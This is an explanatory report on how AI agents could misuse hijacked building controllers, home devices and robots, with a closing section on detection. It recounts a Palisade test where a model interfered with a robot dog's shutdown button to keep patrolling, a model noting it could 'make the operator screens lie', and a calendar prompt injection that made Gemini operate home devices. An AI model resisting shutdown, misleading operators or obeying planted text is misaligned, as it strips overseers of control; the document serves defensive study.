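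The attackers became the only people who could reprogram most of the building's devices, but they didn't ask for money. The devices kept no logs, so Limes couldn't tell who the attackers were or what they wanted. Other firms soon reported similar attacks.

### The supermarket freezers

A much larger series of attacks began in October 2026, when refrigeration units in French supermarkets warmed up overnight. Kovacs (2026), in *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*, puts the number of affected stores at roughly 700. CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), an alert from the French government's cybersecurity response team, confirmed that attackers had compromised many controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. The alert told owners to disconnect the controllers or restrict access to them.

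The Danfoss hacks count as an attack on building systems because the devices are supervisory controllers, which coordinate a shop's heating and ventilation as well as its refrigeration (IntelFusions, *France warns of mass hacks of Danfoss store controllers*, 2026).

Three weeks after the French alert, hackers hit European supermarket fridges again. ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports problems in at least half a dozen countries, including Sweden, Belgium, Ireland and Italy. In Belgium, the attackers switched units to defrost mode. One Swedish supermarket found its fridges and freezers set to 50°C. The spoiled food was worth millions of dollars in total.

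The attackers don't seem to have needed to discover anything new. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French fridges were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found the same weakness behind the second wave.

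The attackers gained control of the equipment and used its ordinary functions, such as defrosting, to cause damage. By early November, nobody had publicly identified them, and there was no public evidence that they had used the controllers as relays. A rogue AI could cause the same kind of damage while running on computers elsewhere. It could also repeat a method that worked on one controller wherever it found the same model with the same settings, as the attackers apparently did in hundreds of shops.

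The second wave also showed that a shop's exposure depends heavily on how it connects its equipment. The chief executive of Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration company, told the news agency Belga that most of its customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack. Sabcobel's technicians spent the night disconnecting affected units. In Sweden, the supermarket chain Ica said the attack had reached only a small number of its stores, whose connections were outside the company's central network.

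## How secure are home devices and consumer robots?

Unlike the hacked supermarket controllers, most home devices aren't directly reachable from the internet, because a home router normally blocks connections that start from outside. Criminals have still taken over millions of home devices through weaknesses in the device, the vendor's cloud service or the supply chain.

A device is weak if, for example, it keeps a default password or obeys anyone on the home network. An intruder has to reach and break into each device separately, but can often run programs on it afterwards. A weakness in the vendor cloud can expose thousands of devices at once, but it usually doesn't let the intruder install anything, and the manufacturer can fix it for everyone on its own servers. A supply-chain weakness means the device already contained malware when the customer bought it. Owners can do little about this,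 since a factory reset normally restores the same built-in software.

### Mirai and its descendants

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, was the first botnet to show how much damage home devices could do. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, and tried to log in to them with about 60 common factory passwords. This gave it control of roughly 600,000 devices at its peak. Criminals used them for DDoS attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. In October 2016, one attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

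Mirai's three authors pleaded guilty in 2017, but they had already published the code, and other criminals still build on it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet from August 2026 that uses Mirai's framework to turn hijacked network equipment into relays. Later malware is often harder to remove than Mirai, which stayed only in a device's working memory and disappeared on restart. A restarted device with the same password could still catch Mirai again within minutes.

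### TV boxes that came with malware

Researchers found the first BADBOX botnet in 2023. It consisted of low-cost Android phones, tablets and TV boxes with a backdoor built into their software. SecurityWeek's *BadBox Botnet Powered by 1 Million Android Devices Disrupted* notes that some of these devices were in American public schools. Germany cut off part of the botnet in December 2024, but a second version, BADBOX 2.0, soon grew much larger.

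HUMAN Security, the company that discovered BADBOX 2.0, counted more than a million infected devices. Many were infected before they were sold, and others when their owners installed an app from an unofficial store. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports over 10 million. HUMAN's count came a few months earlier, but the tenfold difference suggests the two companies were also counting different things.

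The criminals made money from the devices in two ways. They collected fees for hidden advertisements that the devices loaded but no one saw. They also used the devices as residential proxies, which are relays that pass a stranger's internet traffic through someone's home connection, so that the traffic appears to websites to come from an ordinary household.

HUMAN Security, Google and others partly disrupted the BadBox botnet in 2025. According to SC Media's *Expanded BadBox botnet partly disrupted*, they redirected more than 500,000 devices to servers that the criminals didn't control, and Google removed 24 malicious apps from its store. HUMAN Security reports that the criminals eventually gave up on the advertising fraud. Google then sued them in New York in July.

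But the boxes were still in people's homes. In July 2026, Google and the FBI disrupted NetNut, which rented out residential proxies. Google estimated that NetNut's network had at least 2 million devices. SecurityWeek's *Google, FBI Disrupt NetNut Residential Proxy Network Powered by Millions of Devices* reports that some of those devices came from BADBOX 2.0, and that NetNut's customers included criminals and spies. A year after Google's lawsuit, some BADBOX devices were apparently still in use as paid relays.

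The most recent case, XCPE, is also the clearest supply-chain failure. Google and its partners dismantled this botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes in November 2026. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that Google blamed the manufacturer, Videostrong, for putting malware in the boxes and selling criminals access to them. The takedown probably also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other devices, including karaoke machines and Android-based healthcare equipment.

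Avoiding unknown brands reduces the risk of buying a compromised device but doesn't remove it. Google emphasised in 2025 that the BADBOX 2.0 devices were uncertified and lacked its security protections, but Videostrong was a certified Android TV manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes*.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

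The Aisuru/Kimwolf botnet grew mainly by exploiting poorly secured devices. It began in August 2024 as Aisuru, which infected devices such as cameras and routers, according to *Kimwolf v7*, a report by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team. Around August 2025, the same operators moved on to Android TV boxes with new malware, Kimwolf.

Kimwolf spread to devices that were assumed to be safe behind a home router. Some TV boxes come with a developer's tool switched on that accepts commands from the home network without a password. Kimwolf's operators reached these boxes through residential proxies, which are devices in people's homes that relay outside traffic. One proxy could therefore expose other devices in the same home, so counts of devices on the open internet understate how many an intruder can reach.

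In January 2026 Krebs on Security reported that Kimwolf was also surprisingly common in corporate and government networks. An infected TV box could in principle send commands to building controllers on the same network if they used the original BACnet. The published analyses of Kimwolf describe proxying and DDoS attacks, not attempts to operate buildings.

*Kimwolf Exposed*, a report by the Chinese security laboratory XLab, shows how hard it is to measure such a botnet. In early December 2025, XLab took over one of the domain names that infected devices used to find their operators. It saw 2.7 million IP addresses over three days, with a peak of 1.83 million in one day. The three-day total overstates the number of devices, because home IP addresses change and the same device can be counted more than once. But XLab could see only part of the botnet, and many devices were switched off at any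 given time, so it estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million. A month later, Krebs on Security put the figure at more than 2 million, while American prosecutors, in a statement reprinted by Alaska Native News, said "over a million".

XLab found that Kimwolf mostly relayed traffic and carried out relatively few attacks. But over three days in November 2025, its operators sent 1.7 billion attack commands, apparently to show off. Court documents attribute only about 25,000 commands to Kimwolf in total, so XLab must have been counting something different, perhaps each target of each command.

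The largest attack that XLab linked to Kimwolf reached nearly 30 terabits a second. If 1.8 million devices had shared that equally, each would have sent about 17 megabits a second, which many home connections can manage. The attack needed many internet connections but very little processing power per device, so it doesn't show whether the same boxes could run a large AI model together.

Shutting the botnet down took several attempts. XLab reports that someone disabled Kimwolf's control addresses at least three times. After one takedown on 4 December 2025, new malware with six replacement addresses appeared within two days. The operators then began publishing their current address on a blockchain, where no single company could delete it.

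Police had more success going after the botnets' servers and suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes an operation on 19 March 2026 against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices. American investigators seized servers and domain names while police in Canada and Germany pursued the suspected operators. Aisuru and its successor had by then been active for about 19 months. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in May Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf.

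| Botnet | Main devices | Estimated size | Main uses | What disrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Cameras, recorders, routers | About 600,000 at its peak | DDoS attacks | Guilty pleas in 2017, though the code is still in use |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Low-cost Android devices, especially TV boxes | Over 1 million (HUMAN) or over 10 million (Google) | Advertising fraud, proxies | Redirected traffic and a lawsuit in 2025 |
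| Aisuru and Kimwolf | Cameras and routers, then TV boxes | Over 1.8 million for Kimwolf alone (XLab) | Proxies, DDoS attacks | Server seizures in March 2026 and an arrest in May |
| XCPE | TV boxes | Over 1.3 million | Proxies, advertising fraud | Google's legal action in November 2026 |

These botnets are strong evidence that home devices can work as relays on a very large scale, often for months without their owners noticing. A rogue AI with money might not need to hijack the devices itself, because it could rent access from proxy companies. Closing a company like NetNut can cut off many customers at once, so these companies are useful places to intervene.

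### The DJI robot vacuums

In February 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI offered no way to do this, so he decided to write his own app. He used an AI coding assistant to help him work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* identifies the assistant as Anthropic's Claude Code.

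Fortune (2026) reports that Azdoufal extracted a security token, data meant to prove that he owned his particular vacuum. When his app presented the token, DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The servers checked that the token was genuine but not which vacuum it belonged to, so he gained this access without guessing a password or breaking into anyone's home network.

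According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the man could access the machines' live video, microphone audio, floor maps and status information. In one demonstration, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he watched a journalist's vacuum clean the living room. He told The Verge, a technology news site, about the problem instead of exploiting it.

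Accounts differ on whether DJI has fully fixed the flaw. IAPP says that DJI fixed it after learning of it. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* says that DJI was still working on it, and Barrientos, in *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums*, reports several patches but some remaining gaps. Most likely, DJI quickly stopped its servers from accepting one owner's token for other people's vacuums, but took longer to address other weaknesses discovered at the same time.

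The AI assistant helped one person understand an undocumented system, which might otherwise have taken much longer or required a specialist. It didn't choose the project or set out to find other people's vacuums, and the flaw would have existed without it. But working out how an unfamiliar device communicates is one of the harder steps for an intruder, and a consumer AI product could already help with it.

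A similar flaw would let a rogue AI control the vacuums, but not run on them or relay traffic through them. Azdoufal's app ran on his own computer, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he could install programs on the vacuums. The owners' routers didn't protect them, because the vacuums had opened the connections to DJI themselves. But DJI could cut off access to all 7,000 machines from its own servers, which nobody can do for millions of TV boxes when the weakness is in each box.

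### Flaws in other robots

Ecovacs, one of the largest makers of robot vacuums, has had security problems with both its devices and its user accounts. In August 2024 the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that someone within Bluetooth range, which could be more than 100 metres, could take over several Ecovacs models and then use their cameras and microphones over the internet. Ecovacs first told owners they had little reason to worry because such an attack needed specialist tools, but later promised to fix the flaws.

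In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities. Racist abuse came from one vacuum's speaker in a Minnesota family's living room, and another vacuum chased a dog in Los Angeles. Ecovacs blamed passwords that the owners had also used on other websites, and said it found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. However, researchers had previously shown that someone could bypass the PIN meant to protect the camera. Ecovacs promised a further security update for November 2024.

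Flaws in robots made by Unitree matter more for this subject. Unitree is a Chinese company that sells some of the cheapest legged and humanoid robots. In early 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undocumented remote-access service on its Go1 robot dogs. Anyone with the right key could see which dogs were online and connect to them. Unitree denied deliberately installing a back door. It said someone had obtained the management key for another company's service, and it shut down the access.

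That September, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up process of several newer Unitree models, including the Go2 dog and the G1 humanoid. An intruder could use it to take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range without using the internet. The researchers said that Unitree had stopped answering them before they went public. Unitree then announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

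Spread by Bluetooth would matter most where several robots work close together, such as in a laboratory or warehouse. The researchers described this as a possibility, and no outbreak is known. Complete control of a robot is more useful to an intruder than complete control of a TV box, because the robot can move and some versions carry a Jetson module that could run a small model. An intruder who also reached that module could use the same machine for hosting, relaying and control, and few other home devices could do all three well.

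### TuxBot, a botnet that an AI helped to write

In July 2026 Unit 42 published an analysis of TuxBot v3, a set of programs for building and running a botnet of home devices. Unit 42 had found the toolkit's complete source code and concluded that a large language model wrote a significant part of it.

The evidence was in the code, where the developer had left the model's working notes. These included remarks such as "Wait, where is the command?" and references to what "the user" wanted. About 60 files also began with the same warning that the code was only for education and authorised research. The model had added the warning while complying with the request, and the developer never removed it.

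TuxBot can run on 17 types of processor, survive a restart, remove rival malware and receive commands through several channels. It includes a proxy, and its operators can sell DDoS attacks to customers. Unit 42 thinks one person may have built TuxBot. That would be a real change from earlier botnets of similar complexity, even though TuxBot reuses a lot of code from other people's malware.

But only about 70% of it worked. The developer had planned to attack more than 30 families of device through known software flaws, but all three of the main systems for these attacks failed. One was never switched on, another rejected its own files and the third scrambled its instructions. The control server's code also included a false statement that it protected passwords with a particular method. Many of the bugs came from code that looked convincing, and Unit 42 says a careful reading would have caught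 them.

The parts of TuxBot that do work rely mostly on old methods. It tries 1,496 username and password combinations, about 25 times as many as Mirai did, and also looks for Android devices with the same developer tool that exposed TV boxes to Kimwolf. With AI, the developer produced a much bigger program but did not gain a reliable new way into devices.

TuxBot's broken features may not stay broken for long. Unit 42 repaired several of them with a handful of requests to a language model, and the developer could do the same. Samples began appearing in January 2026, a control server was online by March, and six new samples turned up in April. The live server differed slightly from the recovered code, so the operator probably has another version. Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many devices TuxBot has infected.

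TuxBot's developer used an AI model in developing the malware, but the finished program contains no AI and only follows its code, so it is not a rogue AI. If the model's provider had banned the developer the day after release, the operator would still have controlled every infected device.

### Has an AI run a botnet of home devices?

In the closest documented cases, AI models in data centres helped people run botnets. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* (August 2026) analyses malware whose control program regularly sends information about the botnet to a language model on NVIDIA's cloud service. The model recommends actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and the program queues them. A person must approve important actions, but the program can carry out minor tasks such as record-keeping by itself.

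That approval is a fairly weak form of human control because a single command runs everything in the queue, but the model still can't launch an attack or recruit devices on its own through this system. The infected machines don't run a model either. ToxNetV2 targets computers with a type of Arm processor common in newer hubs and TV boxes, and Cyber Security News notes that it can reach poorly secured devices on the internet. Joe Security examined the program, so its findings cover what ToxNetV2 can do but not how many homes it has entered.

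An AI agent operated a real botnet in spring 2026, though it consisted of eight PCs rather than home devices. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes 200 sessions in which a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through a computer's command line. He used the botnet to get into a dental clinic's records. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and the agent did the technical work. It moved the botnet to a new control server in six minutes, then helped find out why the infected machines hadn't reconnected.

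The agent also set up a residential proxy for him and made 59 suggestions he hadn't asked for. But when he asked it to build a program that could spread itself across a network, it refused, and he moved on to something else. The agent was following a criminal's instructions throughout, so this was misuse of an AI rather than an AI going rogue.

Neither case involved a model running on a home device, and no published case appears to show an AI independently taking over and commanding such devices.

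## Can AI agents operate physical equipment, and what limits the harm?

An AI agent can gain control of equipment by breaking in, as the attackers did with the supermarket fridges, or by misusing access that someone has given it. For example, a home assistant that is allowed to unlock the front door doesn't need to hack the lock. Changing default passwords and installing patches helps keep intruders out, but it doesn't prevent the misuse of granted access, because the device accepts commands from any account its owner has approved.

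Ordinary home products now let owners give AI assistants control of physical devices. Amazon opened Alexa+, its assistant based on language models, to everyone in the United States in February 2026, and Google began replacing the older assistant on its home speakers with Gemini in late 2025. Both can operate lights, thermostats and locks that the owner has connected.

Owners of large buildings have been slower to hand over control, and they usually give the AI a narrower job. Since 2018, for example, Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres. That system isn't a language model, and local controls check its instructions against limits the operators chose.

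The US intelligence agency NSA (2025), CISA, Australia's cybersecurity centre and others released *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* in December 2025. Its release suggests that industrial operators were already adopting AI or planning to. The security company Recorded Future (2026) reported in May that robots were moving from pilot programmes into regular use. It's unclear how many homes and buildings let a language model command their equipment.

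### Breaking into a model factory

The most relevant break-in test comes from Booz Allen, an American consulting and technology company. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, describes an isolated mock manufacturing plant at the company's laboratory in Virginia. It had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It also had a SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant.

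Booz Allen gave frontier models, the most advanced available, eight objectives, and they met all of them. The models mapped the network, wrote attack code and got into the systems that run production. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls, as Townsend (2026) also reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*.

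The models had little human help. Booz Allen's staff told them which parts of the network to work in, but gave them no engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment. As a safety rule, the models had to stop and get a person's approval before every physical action, but this gave them no technical help.

The plant's firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. However, the models often switched methods or found another route. An alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and 16 minutes is not long for a person to notice an intrusion, understand it and respond.

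A single SCADA gateway had live, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller that the model had identified, so access to the gateway gave access to all of them. The model noted that it could send commands to the controllers while also being able to "make the operator screens lie". A Niagara platform can play a similar role in an office building.

The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols. Both methods also work on a lot of building equipment, so although the test site imitated a factory, the results would probably carry over to many building management systems.

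Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security testing at the same laboratory, and it promotes Vellox Labs Guile as a defence against autonomous attacks. The company also built the plant and chose the objectives. All eight objectives were met, but some runs met obstacles that others didn't, so this is not the same as a 100% success rate.

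### Other evidence on industrial attacks

A larger study shows how much models differ. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. The models made 2,520 attempts at complete plans:

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
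|---|---|
| The three best | roughly 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest non-American open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The open-weight scores matter most for an agent that runs its own model, because no company can cut off its access. But the models only had to write plans, not operate equipment. A plan can look complete and still fail when a controller rejects a command, as one did in Booz Allen's laboratory. On the other hand, Frenos used a fairly simple program to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have improved their results.

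Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a project from a year earlier, in summer 2025, in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a model water treatment plant. They estimated that with Claude the work took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had built tools for Claude in advance, so it worked much less independently than the AI in the Booz Allen test. But when one tool failed, Claude chose another known method without being told to.

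By May 2026, models needed less help. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

Attackers have also begun to use AI against industrial targets, though the two cases here involve people misusing AI rather than rogue AI agents. Pogorelec describes an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations in which the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks. The AI identified a water-management interface as a possible way into the physical equipment, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment. In August, *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, 2026) reported a federal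 warning about hackers using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers.

### The calendar invitation that operated a home

The best-known demonstration of misused access took place in an apartment. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, researchers from Israeli universities and the security company SafeBreach, used prompt injection, planting text that makes an AI follow someone else's instructions. They put the text in a calendar invitation, which Gemini read with the rest of the calendar when the user asked about upcoming events.

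Gemini then switched off lights, opened the shutters and turned on the boiler. The user had to be talking to Gemini for this to work, but didn't ask it to operate any of these devices. The researchers relied on permissions that Gemini already had, so they couldn't have operated anything that Gemini couldn't reach. They hadn't broken into the boiler, the home network or Google's servers.

The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google added protections before they published in August. Gemini now uses filters trained to recognise malicious instructions, removes suspicious links and asks the user to confirm some sensitive actions. Google said it knew of no one who had used the technique to cause harm.

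These measures make the attack harder but don't rule it out. A filter can miss wording unlike anything in its training, and people may approve a request without reading it. Confirmation is probably the stronger protection for a door lock or a boiler, because it works even if the filter misses the planted text. But owners automate their homes partly to avoid such requests.

A rogue AI could send a calendar invitation as easily as a person could, without prior access to the home. If the assistant itself went rogue, filtering calendar entries would not stop it, and the owner would depend on confirmations and on limits to the assistant's permissions.

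### Language models driving robots

A language model is too slow to keep a walking robot balanced, so the robot's own software handles balance and motor control while the model processes camera images and chooses commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left". A model running in a distant data centre can therefore drive a robot.

Models were still poor at controlling mobile robots in late 2025. The AI testing company Andon Labs had several models use a robot vacuum to help deliver butter in an office. The tasks included finding the right package, noticing that a person had moved and waiting for someone to take the butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot. The models had particular trouble planning routes with several steps. Newer models would probably do better, but the test shows that skill with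 computers doesn't guarantee that a model can steer a robot around a room well.

AI can also help people with the preparation. In 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts to program a robot dog. The team with access to Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Much of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, which an intruder would also have to do.

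Palisade Research tested whether a model controlling a robot dog would let someone turn it off. The model's task was to patrol a room, and it could see a person press a shutdown button. In 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model interfered with the shutdown by changing the software that made the button work, so that it could continue patrolling.

The 30% figure is very uncertain because there were few physical trials, but the experiment shows that a model with legitimate access to a robot can disable a safeguard that nobody asked it to touch. The model may have done this only to finish the patrol, which it couldn't do if someone switched the robot off, so the experiment doesn't show that it wanted to survive.

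In all these tests, people had connected the model to the robot. A rogue AI would need to be given the same access or gain it through a flaw like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up.

### What an agent could do with control

Watching people is probably the easiest use of this equipment. A home camera or robot vacuum can show who is in a room, as the DJI case demonstrated, and Recorded Future warns that a hijacked robot can transmit sensitive information about its surroundings. An office BMS may have no cameras, but its motion sensors and door records can reveal when people come and go. The equipment can keep working normally, so the occupants may have no reason to suspect anything.

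Changing the temperature is more noticeable and usually less harmful. Most people in an overheated office can open a window or go home. Losing heat on a winter night is much more serious for a frail person living alone, and it can freeze water pipes.

A data centre has less time to respond. If its cooling stops while the servers keep running, the air warms at a rate of

degrees per second = heat from the servers / heat needed to warm the air by one degree

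Suppose a server room contains 500 cubic metres of air and its machines produce 200 kilowatts of heat. Warming that air by one degree Celsius takes about 600 kilojoules, so it would warm by one degree every three seconds if it absorbed all the heat. The machines, floor and walls also absorb heat, which slows the rise considerably, but a densely packed room can still overheat within minutes.

Servers slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, so the most likely result of overheating is an outage rather than ruined hardware. An outage can still do serious harm. In October 2023, a contractor working on the cooling system of a data centre in Singapore mistakenly sent a signal that closed some valves. The government told parliament that the resulting outage hit the banks DBS and Citibank, and that about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. An intruder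 in the same control system could have sent a similar signal on purpose, although TrendAI's study didn't establish that any data centre's controls are exposed.

An agent with control of many buildings or homes might also try to disrupt the electricity grid by switching on their equipment all at once. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated this on a model of the Polish grid. A sudden 1% rise in demand at the summer peak caused a chain of failures that cut off 86% of the load. They estimated that an attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners to cause that rise.

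In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick modeled a North American grid with more of its automatic protections, which disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. They found that an attack could still cause local blackouts, but that a collapse of the whole grid was much less likely than the earlier study suggested.

The danger to the grid depends heavily on the type of device. An air conditioner uses roughly a kilowatt, while a robot vacuum might draw 30 watts when it charges, so it would take about seven million vacuums to match 210,000 air conditioners. Criminals' botnets of cameras and TV boxes are therefore a poor guide to that danger.

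### What attackers did to American water systems

The attacks on American water utilities in 2026 show how much damage human attackers can do with simple methods. On 30 July, CISA warned that attackers were getting into industrial controllers that utilities had left open to the internet. Censys reports that the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and altered the controllers' network addresses to disconnect them. Also on 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency reported incidents in at least seven states and named two series of small Rockwell Automation controllers as targets.

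Pogorelec reports that attacks on water utilities caused flooding and loss of pressure. Some utilities ran their equipment by hand for long periods, and some had to tell residents to boil their water. Low pressure is a health risk because contaminated water can seep into the pipes through leaks, so a utility may issue a boil-water notice before it knows whether the water is contaminated.

The attackers caused this disruption simply by taking the controls away from the operators. They did not need to understand water treatment or design a dangerous sequence of commands. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against the kind of controllers that water utilities use. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory did more complicated things than the water attackers had to. Lack of skill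 is therefore unlikely to stop a capable agent from causing similar disruption.

Manual operation limited the damage. Workers can open a valve or start a pump at the equipment itself without the controller's password, but they have to know how and get there in time. The French supermarkets' freezers warmed up overnight, when few people would have been there to notice. A small utility might manage one failed pumping station but not ten at once. Operators also have to realise that something is wrong, which could take much longer if an intruder has made their screens show normal readings.

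### Safety devices that ignore the network

Many machines have a safety cut-out that works without a computer. An electric water heater, for example, typically has a thermostat, a separate switch that cuts the power if the water gets too hot, and a valve that opens if the pressure or temperature rises too far. The switch and the valve cannot be controlled over the network, so turning on a boiler through Gemini is much more likely to waste energy than to cause an explosion.

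Air handlers often have a similar switch that stops the fan before cold air can freeze the water in the heating coil. Fire alarms are usually a separate system that the BMS can monitor but doesn't control. An agent that took over the BMS could keep an alarm off the facilities staff's screens, but in a properly designed building it couldn't stop the sirens.

Engineers design each safety device for a particular danger, so it may not protect against others. A cut-out that protects a freezer's compressor may do nothing to protect the food if someone sets the temperature to 50°C. It also won't help if a maintenance worker has bypassed it to stop false alarms, or if it has failed and nobody has tested it.

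Some safety systems are computers and can be attacked like any other computer. In 2017, hackers used malware called Triton to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because of a mistake in the malware, and the shutdown exposed the attack. Better-written malware might have left the plant running without the protection of those controllers.

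Giving an AI responsibility for safety would create another gap. *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*, a blog post from the security vendor Zentera, notes that the December 2025 international guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment. It also calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

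### Doors

Fire rules make it hard to trap people in a building. Most countries require exits that people can open from the inside without a key or password. In the United States, magnetic locks on exit doors generally have to release when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds. Many also need a button beside the door that cuts the lock's power directly, without going through the access-control computer. Most home smart locks have a knob that opens them from the inside.

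An agent could more easily keep people out than lock them in, because fire rules protect people who are leaving, not an employee trying to get in or a paramedic without a key. The rules also don't stop an intruder from unlocking every door, which could help a thief.

The protection is weaker in prisons and in some psychiatric and dementia wards, where staff control the exits. A badly installed lock or a blocked fire exit can also defeat it in ordinary buildings.

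### Weak motors and short battery lives

Most consumer robots are too small to do much physical damage. A robot vacuum weighs around 4 kilograms and can't climb stairs, so usually the worst it could do is trip someone. Unitree's Go2 robot dog weighs about 15 kilograms and runs for one to two hours on its standard battery. The company's G1 humanoid weighs about 35 kilograms, runs for about two hours, and can lift only a few kilograms with each arm.

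These limits are weakest for humanoids. A 35-kilogram machine can injure a child by falling over, and larger models are stronger. In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure, an American humanoid maker, alleged in a lawsuit that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations. A short battery life also offers less protection if the robot can return to its charger by itself.

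In Palisade's experiment, the model could defeat the shutdown button because the button depended on software the model could change. It couldn't have done the same to a switch that physically disconnects the battery.

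## How could misuse of these devices be noticed?

A switch that disconnects a robot's battery is useful only if someone realises that the robot needs to be switched off. Thermostats, hubs and controllers are even harder to monitor than robots, because most sit in a ceiling or on a shelf where nobody looks at them for months. The signs of misuse depend on whether a rogue AI is running a model on the device, relaying traffic through it or controlling the equipment.

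### What each use would look like

Hosting a model usually begins with a large download. A 27-billion-weight model for a BMS server, at 13.5 gigabytes, would take an hour and a half to download over a 20-megabit-per-second connection. Once the model was running, the processor would stay busy for long periods, the device would get hotter, and its normal work might slow down.

An office PC can report all of this, and the IT department can install security software on it, but this is rarely possible on smaller devices. *Closing the Loop* (Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay, 2026) points out that the vast majority of connected devices have no defences of their own and can't run the security programs that companies put on PCs. The owner of a home hub might notice only that it was warm and slow to respond, and a bad software update can cause the same symptoms.

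Relaying involves less data, but it continues as long as the relay is in use. A hijacked controller would contact an address it had never used before, often at regular intervals to check for instructions. If it passed on other people's traffic, it would also send about as much data as it received, which is unusual for a thermostat. A new address doesn't prove misuse, though, because manufacturers sometimes move their cloud services.

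Misuse may leave no trace except the command and its effect on the building. *BACnet Protocol* (Niedermaier, 2026), a short teaching guide, recommends recording every command that changes a value or restarts a device. It also suggests watching for unexpected changes to timetables and target temperatures, activity after hours, and unknown machines searching for devices on the network. A contractor working late could also cause any of these. Occupants sometimes notice first, as when shop staff found warm freezers.

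### Knowing what is on the network

Recognizing an unfamiliar device requires an inventory of the known ones. A useful inventory records each device's model, software version and network address, who is responsible for it, and which machines it normally contacts. It also has to include the modems and gateways that contractors install, which are the most likely to be missing.

Once a building's owner has an inventory, they can monitor the traffic passively. A network switch copies every message to a separate computer, which records the messages without sending anything to the controllers. Old controllers can crash when a security scanner sends them unexpected messages, and passive monitoring avoids that risk. The free monitoring program Zeek can read BACnet with an add-on from CISA and Idaho National Laboratory, so it can record which machine changed which setting.

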